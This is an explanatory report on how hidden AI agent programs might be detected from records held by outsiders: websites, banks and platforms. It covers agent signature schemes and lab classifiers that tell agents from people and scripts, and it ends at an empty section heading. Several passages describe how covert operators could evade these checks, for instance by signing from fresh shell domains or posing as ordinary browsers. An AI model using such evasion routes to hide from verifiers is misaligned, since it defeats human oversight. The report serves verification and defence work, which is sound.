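# External footprints of covertly deployed AI agents on the web and in financial systems

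## What outsiders can see of a covert AI agent program

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. Its operator is the person or organization that runs it and answers for it, which may not be the company that made the model. An organization has an undeclared agent program if it develops or runs agents and hides them from those entitled to know, such as a regulator or a treaty partner. These agents may still load web pages, open accounts, publish code, send messages and pay for things, and other parties keep records of these actions. An agent's external footprint consists of all records of its activity held by anyone other than its developer or operator.

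Agents that stay entirely inside a developer's own systems leave no external footprint, so no improvement in detecting footprints would reveal them. A laboratory could have thousands of agents write code in its private repositories and run experiments on its own machines, and no website, bank or network company would have a record of it.

### Why anyone would look

Proposals to restrict which AI systems people may build create the demand for this kind of evidence. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, last revised in March 2025, the physicist Aguirre (2023) wants to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence and build what he calls Tool AI instead. In the short version on the essay's website, nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until someone can guarantee that they are secure.

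Other proposals set different limits on agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would permit narrow agents. Developers would train these on limited data for a single task, or distill them from a general model, and allow them only the actions the task requires, such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes only fully autonomous agents, and attributes much of the confusion about agents to research and marketing that don't distinguish between levels of autonomy.

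An inspector would have trouble applying any of these distinctions. A general model that a company lawfully offers as a chatbot becomes an agent once somebody connects it to a browser and lets it run in a loop, with no change to the model or the hardware. A tools-only rule therefore has to cover how people use a system after training, and enforcing it requires a way to detect hidden agents. Some versions of the rule would still allow narrow agents, so finding an agent would not by itself prove a breach.

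### What the verification studies look for

Detailed work on checking compliance with AI agreements concentrates on computer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a scenario in which the United States and China monitor each other and each is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Its methods for finding hidden facilities include satellite photographs, infrared images, power-grid analysis, informants, hacking and intercepted communications. Each side would also track the hundreds to thousands of specialists able to contribute to frontier AI or chip production. The paper includes financial intelligence because a covert project might leave "a substantial money trail", but that trail would consist of purchases of chips, raw materials and data-center parts. An agent's own spending would hardly show up in it.

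Two of their entries come closer. One is "external deployment monitoring", or judging how capable a rival's AI systems are from their economic effects, from the state of automation, or by interacting with them. The other is economic intelligence drawn from public discussion, scientific studies, general statistics and "private financial data". Scher and Thiergart rate the second as highly feasible within one to two years, though they have low confidence in most of their estimates. It would detect a country getting large returns from automation, but the entry doesn't describe what a bank should look for in an account that an agent controls. They also warn that two important uses of advanced AI, AI development and cyber operations, may be difficult to detect, and these are presumably among the uses a verifier would care about most.

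*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, taps on the data that passes between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The paper also lists 15 supplementary methods, each either too limited in scope or too easy to circumvent to be used alone. One is financial auditing, which here means checking whether an organization's documented cash flows add up.

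Open-source intelligence might pick up forbidden AI use through its economic, scientific or military effects. Baker and colleagues warn that these effects may appear only after the harm is done, and later still if a violator uses AI only within one organization, for instance to do AI research. It may also be hard to tell quickly whether an advance came from ordinary work, permitted AI or forbidden AI. They also consider testing the AI products a company offers to the public, but this would miss deployments the public never sees, such as disinformation farms and cyberattack operations. A dishonest company might also recognize the testers by their prompts or network addresses.

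Both studies give very little space to traces on platforms and payment networks, which is defensible given their purposes. Baker and colleagues cover only activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly to keep verification out of smaller computing clusters and consumer hardware. An agent program could be far smaller. For small deployments of frontier models, they expect the staff-based layers of verification to be unreliable because so few people need to know about the deployment. They expect the same of power sensors because a small deployment's power use falls within the margin of error. They think only the on-chip features and the taps between chips might still work. Scher and Thiergart are no more hopeful about restricting where a model runs. They think control may be feasible but very difficult if the model needs more than about 64 advanced chips, and is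 probably infeasible if it runs on consumer hardware.

So external footprints would be most useful where chip monitoring is weakest. That makes them worth studying, though it doesn't show that they work. More recent treaty drafting still emphasizes hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap the computation used in training and check compliance by tracking chips and their use. It would also apply legal prohibitions and "multifaceted verification" to dangerous research.

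*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs for agents in use. An identifier would indicate "whether and which AI agents are involved in interactions", including when an agent uses outside tools and services. This is close to what a verifier wants to know, but an operator with something to hide can leave the identifier off. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents work at a speed and scale that defeat traditional monitoring, which is a problem even when operators cooperate.

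### Agents, scripted bots and five claims

Automated visitors were common on the internet long before language models, and most of the older kind are scripted bots, programs that repeat steps a person fixed in advance. A scripted bot that checks the price of a flight every hour requests one page, reads the number at a set position and stops. If the airline redesigns the page, the bot fails or records nonsense. An AI agent uses a model to choose its steps, so it would look over the new page, perhaps try the search box or close a pop-up window, and find the price another way.

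A script that uses a language model to word a reply, but always posts the reply in the same place at the same step, is still a scripted bot under this definition, because the model chooses the words but not the actions. The reverse case is harder for an observer to recognize. An agent may decide that the quickest way to do its job is to write and run a short script, and the website's operator then sees the script's activity but not the agent's decisions.

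An observer who notices something odd in the records could be trying to establish any of five claims, and each usually takes more evidence than the one before:

1. **The activity is automated.** No person is clicking or typing. Forms that fill themselves in within a fraction of a second are a fair sign.
2. **A model is choosing the actions.** The observer has to rule out a script, including an elaborate one, and so needs to see how the visitor copes with something its programmer could not have planned for.
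3. **A particular product is at work.** Here the observer compares the behavior with that of known agent software. A secret in-house agent may resemble nothing in the collection, or may resemble the wrong thing.
4. **A particular operator runs it.** Thousands of customers can use the same product, so identifying the product does little to identify the customer. This takes account details, payments or network addresses that lead to someone.
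5. **The operator is hiding a program it should have declared.** The observer needs to know what the rule required, what the operator declared, and whether the activity belongs to a program that the rule covers.

An observer may learn who is responsible before learning whether a model or a script is doing the work. This could happen if a careless operator ran its agents from network addresses registered in its own name. A careful operator would avoid using its own addresses, and would probably rent them and use intermediaries.

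Server logs can contain evidence of automation, but not of what a company told its regulator. To find out whether a company hid a program, someone has to compare the logs with the company's declarations. Even a mismatch may have an innocent explanation, for instance that a contractor ran the agents, or that they were narrow enough to be exempt.

### Who holds which records

Different parties hold the records, which they collect for their own purposes, such as security, billing or legal duty. Six kinds of record holder matter most.

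| Holder | What it typically logs | What it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Network address, time and target of each request; the browser name the visitor's software reports; with extra code in the page, mouse movement and typing rhythm | The person or company behind the address |
| Platform with user accounts (social network, code host, email service) | Sign-up details, log-in times and devices, posts, messages, uploads, contacts between accounts | Assurance that the sign-up details are real |
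| Bank or payment company | The account holder's identity documents, plus amounts, times and payees | Whether a person, a script or a model ordered the payment |
| Blockchain (a public ledger of cryptocurrency transfers) | Sending and receiving addresses, amounts and times, usually open to anyone | The owners' names |
| Network carrier | Which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much | The content, which encryption normally conceals |
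| Model provider | Prompts, the model's replies and the tool actions it requested, for as long as the provider retains them; the paying customer | Anything about models that the operator runs on its own hardware |

The model provider has by far the best view of whether a model is choosing the actions, because the choices pass through its servers. When an operator rents its model from another company, that company's logs could settle the question. When the suspect is itself a model developer, however, it holds those logs, so they are not part of the external footprint. Outsiders then have only less direct evidence. A website can record clicks but not the reasoning behind them, and a bank knows the name on an account but not whether a person or a model is operating it.

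Identifying an agent's operator usually requires matching records from several organizations. A website has an IP address and a time, a carrier may know which subscriber was using that address then, and a bank may know who paid for the subscription. The match fails if one of them has deleted its logs, is in an uncooperative country, or never recorded the relevant detail. Apart from blockchain records, almost none of this information is public, so a verification body (an institution that checks whether parties to an AI rule are following it) would need legal powers to obtain it.

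### Rare programs and false alarms

Even a good detector runs into arithmetic when the thing it looks for is rare. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all accounts that the covert program really runs. Let *c* be the detector's catch rate, the share of the program's accounts that it flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of all other accounts that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to the program, and Bayes' rule gives it as

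precision = (*c* × *b*) / (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

In a hypothetical case, a platform has 10 million accounts and a covert program runs 1,000 of them, so *b* is 0.01%. The detector catches 90% of the program's accounts, which is 900. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 99,990 of the other 9,999,000 accounts. Of the 100,890 flagged accounts, 900 belong to the program, a precision of about 0.9%. At ten minutes per account, checking them all would take about 16,800 hours, or more than eight years for one full-time investigator.

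Lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision far more than raising the catch rate. Even a detector that missed nothing would have a precision of only about 1%, because nearly all the accounts it flagged would be innocent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector flags about 1,000 innocent accounts alongside the 900 guilty ones, so precision rises to about 47% and the ten-minute checks take around two months. Reaching 90% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%, or one mistake in every 100,000 innocent accounts.

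Investigators can get the same result by searching a smaller pool. Suppose a whistleblower's tip narrows the search to 100,000 accounts, including all 1,000 of the program's. The base rate is now 1%, and the original detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, reaches a precision of about 48%. The tip improves precision as much as a hundredfold improvement in the detector would. Combining two different tests can have a similar effect if their mistakes are unrelated, but that is a strong assumption. For example, an employee who works through a corporate network and uses password-filling software might trigger both.

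A detector's precision also depends on whether it is used to find AI agents in general or the covert program in particular. Suppose that ordinary customers' agents run 200,000 of the 10 million accounts for lawful purposes, and that someone builds a perfect detector of AI agents. It flags all 200,000 along with the program's 1,000, so only about 0.5% of the flagged accounts belong to the covert program. This problem grows as lawful agents spread, even if detection keeps improving.

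Actual error rates have to be measured, as researchers have tried to do for code commits on public repositories, and a rate measured on one population may not hold for another. Laboratory tests are especially likely to mislead. If agents make half the visits in a test, a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of about 99%, but on the invented platform its precision is below 1%.

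## Signed identities for agents on the web and on payment networks

Honest operators could make a covert program easier to find by labeling their own agents. If most lawful agents carried an identity that outsiders could check, an investigator could set them aside and examine the rest. Several such schemes are now in use, some for web traffic in general and others for shopping and card payments. All are voluntary, so a verifier has to judge how strongly a missing identity suggests a covert agent.

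### Why the older labels fail

A browser or bot normally sends each website a user-agent string, a short text naming the software making the request. The sender writes that text, so a scraper can call itself Googlebot, the name of Google's search crawler. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* describes such impersonation as a persistent problem. The string also causes trouble for honest operators. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent driving Chromium, an open-source browser, may have to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even if its operator would be happy for the site to recognize it.

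Published lists of IP addresses are harder to fake, but agents often run on rented cloud machines. The cloud company owns and publishes the addresses of these machines. The agent's operator publishes them again, but little connects this second list to the business renting the machines. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is slow and expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. An operator could instead agree on a secret password with each website, but this is impractical beyond a few partners.

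### One signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth, which Meunier and Major specify, uses a cryptographic signature instead. It builds on HTTP message signatures, an internet standard for signing parts of a web request.

Suppose a travel company runs an agent that looks up fares on an airline's website. The company generates two matching keys: a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which can only check them. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory, at a fixed location on its domain. When the agent requests a page from the airline, it adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with the request.

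| Header | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address that leads to the company's key directory |
| Signature-Input | A list of the parts of the request that the signature covers, its creation and expiry times, a short code computed from the public key, and a tag naming Web Bot Auth |
| Signature | The signature itself, which the agent computes with the private key |

The signature must cover either the airline's domain or the full address of the page. It must also cover the Signature-Agent entry, so nobody can substitute another company's address without invalidating the signature. Meunier and Major recommend that the signature expire within 24 hours.

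The airline's server reads the headers and fetches the key directory, unless it already has a copy. It finds the key matching the code in Signature-Input, reassembles the covered parts of the request, and checks the signature against them. If the signature has expired or the domain has been altered, the result is "invalid". If the server can't reach the directory, the result is "unverified". Meunier and Major want servers to treat the two results differently, because an outage at the travel company isn't evidence of dishonesty.

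A signature that meets only the minimum requirements may cover just the site's domain, in which case anyone who observes one request can reuse the signature for any other page on that site until it expires. The agent can limit reuse to one path by signing the path too. The signature still doesn't cover the body of the request, such as the contents of a submitted form, unless the agent also signs a digest of it. A signature in a server log is therefore better evidence of who held the key than of what they did with it. An investigator working from year-old logs would probably also need a copy of the key directory from that time, because operators are supposed to replace their keys from time to time.

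### Who signs and who checks

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, chartered a working group on Web Bot Auth in early 2026. The group's current draft, dated September 1, 2026, is by Meunier of Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, and Major of Google. As of September, the draft had not gone to the steering group that approves standards. The WebBotAuthN Working Group's *DRAFT Charter* had planned that step for April 2026.

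Companies started using the scheme well before that. In August 2025 Cloudflare created a category of "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* defines these as agents that end users generally direct, that run on infrastructure which signs their requests, and that comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first outside members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Operators apply through a form, and Cloudflare lists accepted agents and their traffic in a public directory. Akamai, which sells bot management, also checks signatures at the edge of its network. According to Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, its customers then decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block each verified bot.

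Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user asks for something. In its documentation, Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses, domain-name lookups and user-agent strings for now, as Search Engine Journal reports.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators also publish a "card" giving an agent's name, contact address, purpose and expected rate of requests. A registry in this design is just a list of the cards' web addresses. The cards would help a verifier contact the operator of a declared agent. But operators write their own cards and almost every field is optional, so the operator of a covert agent could describe it as a link checker.

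Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of the share of lawful agent traffic that carries a signature, which is the figure a verifier would most want. Meunier and Major write that most requests carry no signature. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic, but those merchants may be relying on signals other than signatures. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, writes that machines make about 57% of web requests, but does not separate agents from older bots.

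### Card payments

When an agent buys something, the merchant needs to know which agent is making the request, and the payment provider needs proof that the user authorized the purchase, according to AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software. The agent also needs a way to pay without seeing the card number. AP2, a proposed protocol for agent payments, is motivated by the claim that existing payment systems are designed for a person to be present and can't securely confirm an agent's authority.

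Visa, working with Cloudflare, introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. The protocol uses the same message signatures. Developers register their agents with Visa, and merchants check signatures against the keys of registered agents. Each signature covers the merchant's domain and the page, and includes a number that the agent uses only once, so a copied signature fails. A tag marks whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also attach signed payment information and signed details that help the merchant recognize the customer. The exchange is between the agent and the merchant, so what the customer's bank learns depends on what is sent with the payment.

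Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, puts more of the identification into the payment credential. Mastercard registers and verifies an agent, then replaces the customer's card number with an "agentic token", a substitute number for that agent to use with the customer's consent. The merchant receives the token, which is meant to let the issuing bank recognize that an agent made the purchase.

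Payment companies are making similar arrangements. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) says that Link creates a unique digital version of the user's card that only agents using Link can access. Link should therefore be able to distinguish an agent's purchases from those the user makes in person, but the shop may not.

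A verifier with legal access could use these records to list registered agents, their developers and perhaps their purchases. An agent that types an ordinary card number into an ordinary checkout page would not appear in the records.

### The Personal Agent Protocol and its rivals

Many consumer agents log in as their users. The agent collects the customer's password and one-time code, and the login looks normal to the website. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) notes that nothing in such a session records the agent's involvement. Some companies have responded by blocking agents. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, and in October JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts.

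Meta and Sierra, which makes AI systems for customer service, attempt a middle course with the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page dates the announcement to October 6, 2026, and version 1.0 to November 13. A company publishes a file called poppy.json, which lists what it offers to agents and how they can connect. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes how an agent reads the file and can start as a guest, for instance to check whether a product is in stock. For anything involving an account, the customer can sign in on the company's own page and choose whether the agent may only view the account or also change it.

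According to Help Net Security's account of the October draft, the agent identifies itself to a company by pointing to a description of itself at a web address, with no need to register beforehand. The company then issues a session token bound to the agent's cryptographic key, so it can tell the customer and the agent apart in its logs. However, the Personal Agent Protocol website says companies may still let an agent sign in with the user's own credentials. The agent is still identified in that case, but a covert agent could use a stolen or borrowed password without mentioning Poppy.

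Sierra reports that Poppy is enabled for everyone who uses Muse and for every merchant on Shopify, the online-store platform. But the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) found that on November 17, the files at three Shopify shops and at Mercury, a business banking service, were still version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. It also lists signed approvals, and payments tied to them, as future work. Four files are a very small sample, but they are a reason to check whether Poppy works where it is reported as enabled.

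Among the many competing schemes, x401 lets a website ask an agent for proof of whom it represents. Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) gives age, membership of an organization and proof of humanness as examples. The Agent Identity Protocol, a draft posted at the IETF, would require every agent action to be traceable to a human or an authorized organization. This traceability is much closer to what a verifier wants than a signed web request, but only if the operator takes part.

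### What a missing signature shows

Meunier and Major write that an unsigned request gives a server no information about the sender, including whether it is automated, and they reject treating such requests as suspicious. Google, for example, openly runs agents and helped write the standard, yet it sends unsigned requests.

Signing could still help by narrowing the search, but only for an investigator who has another way to spot agents. On the hypothetical platform with 10 million accounts, lawful agents ran 200,000 of them and the covert program ran 1,000. If 90% of the lawful agents signed, an investigator with a perfect detector of AI agents could discard 180,000 accounts, and the covert program's share of the remaining agent accounts would rise from 0.5% to about 4.8%. If 99% signed, its share would reach a third.

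Without a detector, the investigator discards the same 180,000 accounts and still has 9.82 million left, nearly all of them belonging to people. The program's share of the remaining accounts stays at about 0.01%. With an imperfect detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts, discarding the 180,000 would raise precision from about 0.3% to 0.8%. The working group's draft charter rules out work on distinguishing bots from other visitors, so the group won't supply a better detector.

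Discarding signed traffic also carries a risk, because the covert program's requests may be signed. A Browserbase signature identifies Browserbase, not the customer directing the browser. A platform can give different services their own signatures, as Cloudflare does for its URL Scanner, which runs on the company's general browser service. If a platform doesn't separate its customers this way, only its internal records would show which customer sent a request.

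A program could also sign with its own keys, from a domain that a shell company registered last week. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an operator can abandon one address and set up another, and say their protocol is for honest clients that want to be recognized. A valid signature shows that the signer held a key published at a certain address. It doesn't identify the person or company in charge. It also doesn't show that a model chose the actions, since search crawlers and link checkers can sign the same way.

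The inference would be stronger if a rule required signing. A treaty could oblige each party to declare the signing addresses of all its agents and to sign everything they do on outside websites. Any unsigned agent activity would then be a breach, though someone would still need other evidence to trace it to a party. The rule would mainly help by ruling out some innocent explanations, such as a company not having adopted the standard.

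Websites might create similar pressure on their own. In the briefing *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises public services and established businesses to refuse software without a valid operator signature. He also warns that agents working inside a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer, so he recommends spending caps, fresh confirmation for risky actions and a way to undo mistakes. Fullstory, which sells tools for analyzing visitor behavior, also expects some agents to keep using websites without announcing themselves. A ban on unsigned agents could push covert ones further toward posing as ordinary browsers, which would make the unsigned group smaller but harder to search.

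### Gatekeepers and privacy

If websites start refusing unsigned agents, whoever decides which signatures count will have a lot of power over who can run agents on those sites. The draft charter addresses this risk by calling on the working group to pay particular attention to barriers for new bots and sites, and to avoid creating new "choke points" around identity. It also excludes any system for sharing bots' reputations between servers.

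The protocol's designers reply that an operator can publish keys on its own domain without asking permission, and that neither side needs a prior relationship with the other. Guerreiro and colleagues would likewise let a registry be as simple as a file in a public code repository. This answers the objection for the protocol itself, but not for the companies that apply it. Cloudflare decides which agents enter its signed-agents directory, and a small operator could sign every request correctly and still be blocked by sites that only admit agents on such lists.

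The privacy objection concerns the people agents act for. After the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked why anyone wants to identify agents and what doing so means for those people. Meunier and Major concede that signing reduces anonymity. They warn that a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track, and prefer keys that stand for a company or a role. They also recommend changing keys, although this does little to hide an operator from a site that already knows it, because the published address stays the same. They think an operator that wants anonymity should use something else.

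Shopping and payment schemes can't avoid identifying the customer so easily, since they exist to connect an agent to an account. The Personal Agent Protocol's website advertises that a session lets a company follow a user across its website, its programming interfaces and conversations with its own agents. Proof, the company behind x401, partly addresses this with credentials that let people prove their age, nationality or right to act for an organization without handing over a full identity record. A website that accepts such a credential may never receive the person's name, so an investigator would have to ask the company that issued it.

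## Laboratory tests that tell AI agents from people and scripted bots

If an agent doesn't sign its requests, investigators have to recognize it by its software and behavior. To study this, researchers build websites that record everything a visitor does. They send known agents to the site, have people do the same tasks, and train a program, called a classifier, to sort the recordings by source. A fingerprint is a combination of features that recurs often enough to identify a source.

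### What a website can measure

Request timing is the simplest kind of evidence. When a browser opens a page, it fetches a burst of files, and the gaps between bursts show how long the visitor waits before moving on. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to a test site 30 times each. ChatGPT's agent sent short bursts of requests with long pauses between them, Gemini's worked slowly at an even pace, and Claude's was fast and varied little from run to run.

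Before any page content is sent, the browser and server agree on encryption in a step called the TLS handshake. The browser starts with a readable message listing the encryption methods it supports in order of preference. This message varies with the software, and a common tool called JA4 condenses its features into a short code for comparison. In the test by Kang and colleagues, four agents listed the methods in one order and two in another. The difference probably came from the processor in the machine each agent ran on, so the handshake may identify hardware rather than an agent.

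HTTP headers include the browser's name, its preferred languages and the type of file it requests, and these details sometimes contradict each other. Kang and colleagues found that 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent framework, had header combinations that they believe no real browser would send.

Code in the page can also read the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores that the browser reports. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded the same unusual combination.

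Finally, code in the page can record key presses, scrolling and mouse movements. This evidence takes the longest to collect and was the most revealing.

### Telling agents from people

Wang and colleagues tested five commercial agents (OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus) and two open-source ones, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 runs, split between booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 recordings. The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioral features from each recording, trained their classifier on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

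The classifier's F1, which combines precision with the share of each class it catches, was 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.9994 with behavior alone, and a perfect 1 with both. Browser features alone scored lower mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude looked identical when they ran on the same Mac.

Pointer movement and typing were among the clearest differences between the agents and people. People moved the pointer across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target before clicking. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, and Claude normally filled in fields without any key presses. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but only about 1 to 10 milliseconds apart on average, much faster and far more evenly than people.

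Some differences between agents come from how they read a page. An agent that reads the page's underlying structure, the code that lists its buttons and text boxes, can find a button before it appears on screen. Skyvern and Manus often jumped directly to the element they wanted, which fits this design. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll and look repeatedly. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in several short bursts, and Browser Use did both. Wang and colleagues inferred the designs partly from the scrolling, so the match suggests this explanation but doesn't independently confirm it.

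Kang and colleagues saw a similar split in typing. The screenshot-reading agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI entered text character by character, with about 40 to 70 key presses per session. Skyvern and AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework, act on page elements directly and submitted text with almost no key presses.

Kang and colleagues built their test site around five situations meant to bring out such differences:

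- identical-looking buttons, only one of which submits the form
- a scrolling panel with a button at the bottom that reveals more text
- a button that appears only when the pointer is over its panel
- a quiz whose answer buttons have misleading labels in the page's code
- a confirmation that appears 1.5 to 3 seconds after a click.

Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appears under the pointer. The other four agents skipped the delayed confirmation in all 30 runs. The researchers attribute this to the agents planning their list of pages in advance and dropping the last one, but they didn't test this explanation.

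Kang and colleagues' framework, MARK, reached 100% accuracy on six AI agents and 30 human participants, both with all layers combined and with behavior alone. The researchers also ran three traditional web crawlers, but left them out of the combined score because crawlers don't run the code that records behavior. The crawlers were easy to recognize from their requests and handshakes. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly identical handshakes and headers, and with either layer alone the classifier never identified Gemini correctly.

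The perfect score also depends on having data from the whole visit. After three requests, which may be less than one full page load, the combined F1 was a little over 0.6. The performance of Wang and colleagues' classifier leveled off after about one minute of activity with all its features, and after about three minutes with behavior alone.

They also compared FP-Agent with Cloudflare's free bot controls. FP-Agent recognized all seven agents, while Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is on its list of verified bots and so probably identified itself. Cloudflare stopped some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but their agents still finished the tasks. The comparison favors FP-Agent because it was trained on recordings of these same seven agents. The results may not apply to Cloudflare's paid products, and the comparison doesn't cover how many people each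 system would wrongly flag as bots.

### Telling agents from scripts

FP-Agent's data contain no scripted bots, and MARK's crawlers are easy to tell from agents because they don't operate a browser. A script that controls a real browser is a more serious alternative explanation for odd activity.

In January and February 2026, Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents to their test sites, along with scripts built with Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer, three common tools for automating a browser. The researchers made the human visits themselves, on two machines. Their classifier used network addresses, handshakes and browser properties from 1,370 visits and reached an F1 score of 0.993. Agents that ran on the researchers' own machines shared a network with the human visitors and mostly had the same handshakes, so the classifier relied mainly on browser properties to tell them apart. Agents running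 in the cloud were easier to detect.

This shows that default installations of agents and scripting tools look different. The classifier used no behavioral data, so the result doesn't show that a website can detect a model making choices. Four of the six agents control the browser through Playwright, so presumably the settings their makers chose distinguished them from a plain Playwright script. A fixed script running in one of those agents' cloud browsers would probably look like the agent.

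The behavioral features have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues checked Skyvern's source code and found a setting of 10 milliseconds between key presses, close to the 9.5 they measured. A programmer chose that number, and a script using the same code would type at the same speed. It helps to separate signs of automation from signs that a model is choosing:

| Sign | What the studies recorded | Would a script show it? |
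|---|---|---|
| Very fast, even typing | Key presses a few milliseconds apart | Yes |
| Jumping pointer | No movement between clicks | Yes |
| Pauses before actions | Gaps that differ from model to model | It could, if it waits for a slow page or has delays built in |
| Exploring a page | Scrolling in short stages | It could, if a programmer wrote the steps |
| Recovering from errors | Text typed, deleted and typed again; fields refilled | Only for errors its programmer foresaw |
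| Varied tasks | One agent books flights, shops and posts | Only with separate steps written for each task |

The first two signs are well established for these products, but they are evidence only that the activity is automated. Pauses are better evidence that a model is involved, since an agent often has to wait for the model's next decision. AutoGen had the longest gaps between actions in MARK, and Kang and colleagues suggest this is because it calls its model before every action.

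The evidence on error recovery is thinner. Skyvern repeatedly typed text, deleted it and typed something equivalent, possibly because it was trying different wordings from its model. Kang and colleagues suggest that Browser Use sometimes refilled a field after losing track of it. Both are after-the-fact explanations of odd recordings. A better experiment would change a page without warning and compare how agents and scripts respond. Fayolle and colleagues came closest to this when some of their protected pages presented an unexpected challenge. Some agents solved it, but other agents and all three scripting tools got stuck, so a visitor that gets stuck could still be an AI agent.

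### Identifying the model behind an agent

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an observer who knows that a visitor is an agent can also tell which model runs it. Fourteen models answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, all through Midscene.js, a harness (software that connects a model to a browser and carries out its actions). The classifier used 41 features of the timing and content of those actions, and ignored network addresses, headers and browser properties.

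The paper's headline F1 of 0.96 is for the most recognizable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. Averaged over all 14 models, F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79 depending on the task, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Reaching that level takes a fairly long visit, since F1 averaged 0.27 after 10 recorded events and 0.72 after 100.

The main signal was pauses, measured by how much the gaps between events varied, the average time between clicks, and the delay before the first action. Because these could reflect the computers running the model rather than the model itself, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three models on two different serving programs. A classifier trained on data from one program still scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other, which suggests that the signal doesn't depend mainly on the serving program, but they didn't vary the hardware or its location.

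The method fails when the agent uses a harness the classifier wasn't trained on. In a test with six models, a classifier trained on Midscene.js and tested on Browser Use, or the reverse, scored between 0.10 and 0.21, where guessing would give about 0.17. Training on both harnesses raised the score to at least 0.74. Classifiers also did poorly when trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, scoring 0.26 to 0.30. The fingerprint is therefore specific to the combination of model, harness and site.

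### Recognizing a general-purpose agent

Rules that ban general agents but allow narrow ones would require an observer to tell the two apart. None of these four studies tested whether an observer can do this. Each gave its agents a few set tasks, and none included deliberately narrow agents for comparison.

The most relevant sign in the table is varied tasks. All seven agents in Wang and colleagues' study completed all three tasks, which is some evidence that each can handle varied work. But the researchers knew which agent made each visit. An outside observer would have to work out that the flight booking, the purchase and the forum post came from the same agent.

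Recognizing visitors by their behavior is difficult because behavior changes with the task. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behavior alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser features kept the score between 0.93 and 0.97, since a browser's properties don't depend on the task. But two visitors with matching browser properties may only be using the same product.

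Identifying the model wouldn't show whether an agent is narrow or general either, since a narrow agent can run on a general model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found almost no correlation between how easy a model was to identify and how capable it was across the 14 models they tested (*r* = 0.14). UI-TARS, a small model specialized for operating screens, was among the easiest to identify but answered only about 3% of the questions on one test. Claude Opus 4.6 was harder to identify and answered 88%.

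The most direct test would probably be to give a suspected agent unrelated problems on one page and see whether it solves them. This would measure the breadth of its abilities only if it tried the problems, and an agent built to ignore anything outside its assignment might seem less broadly capable than it is.

### From test sites to real investigations

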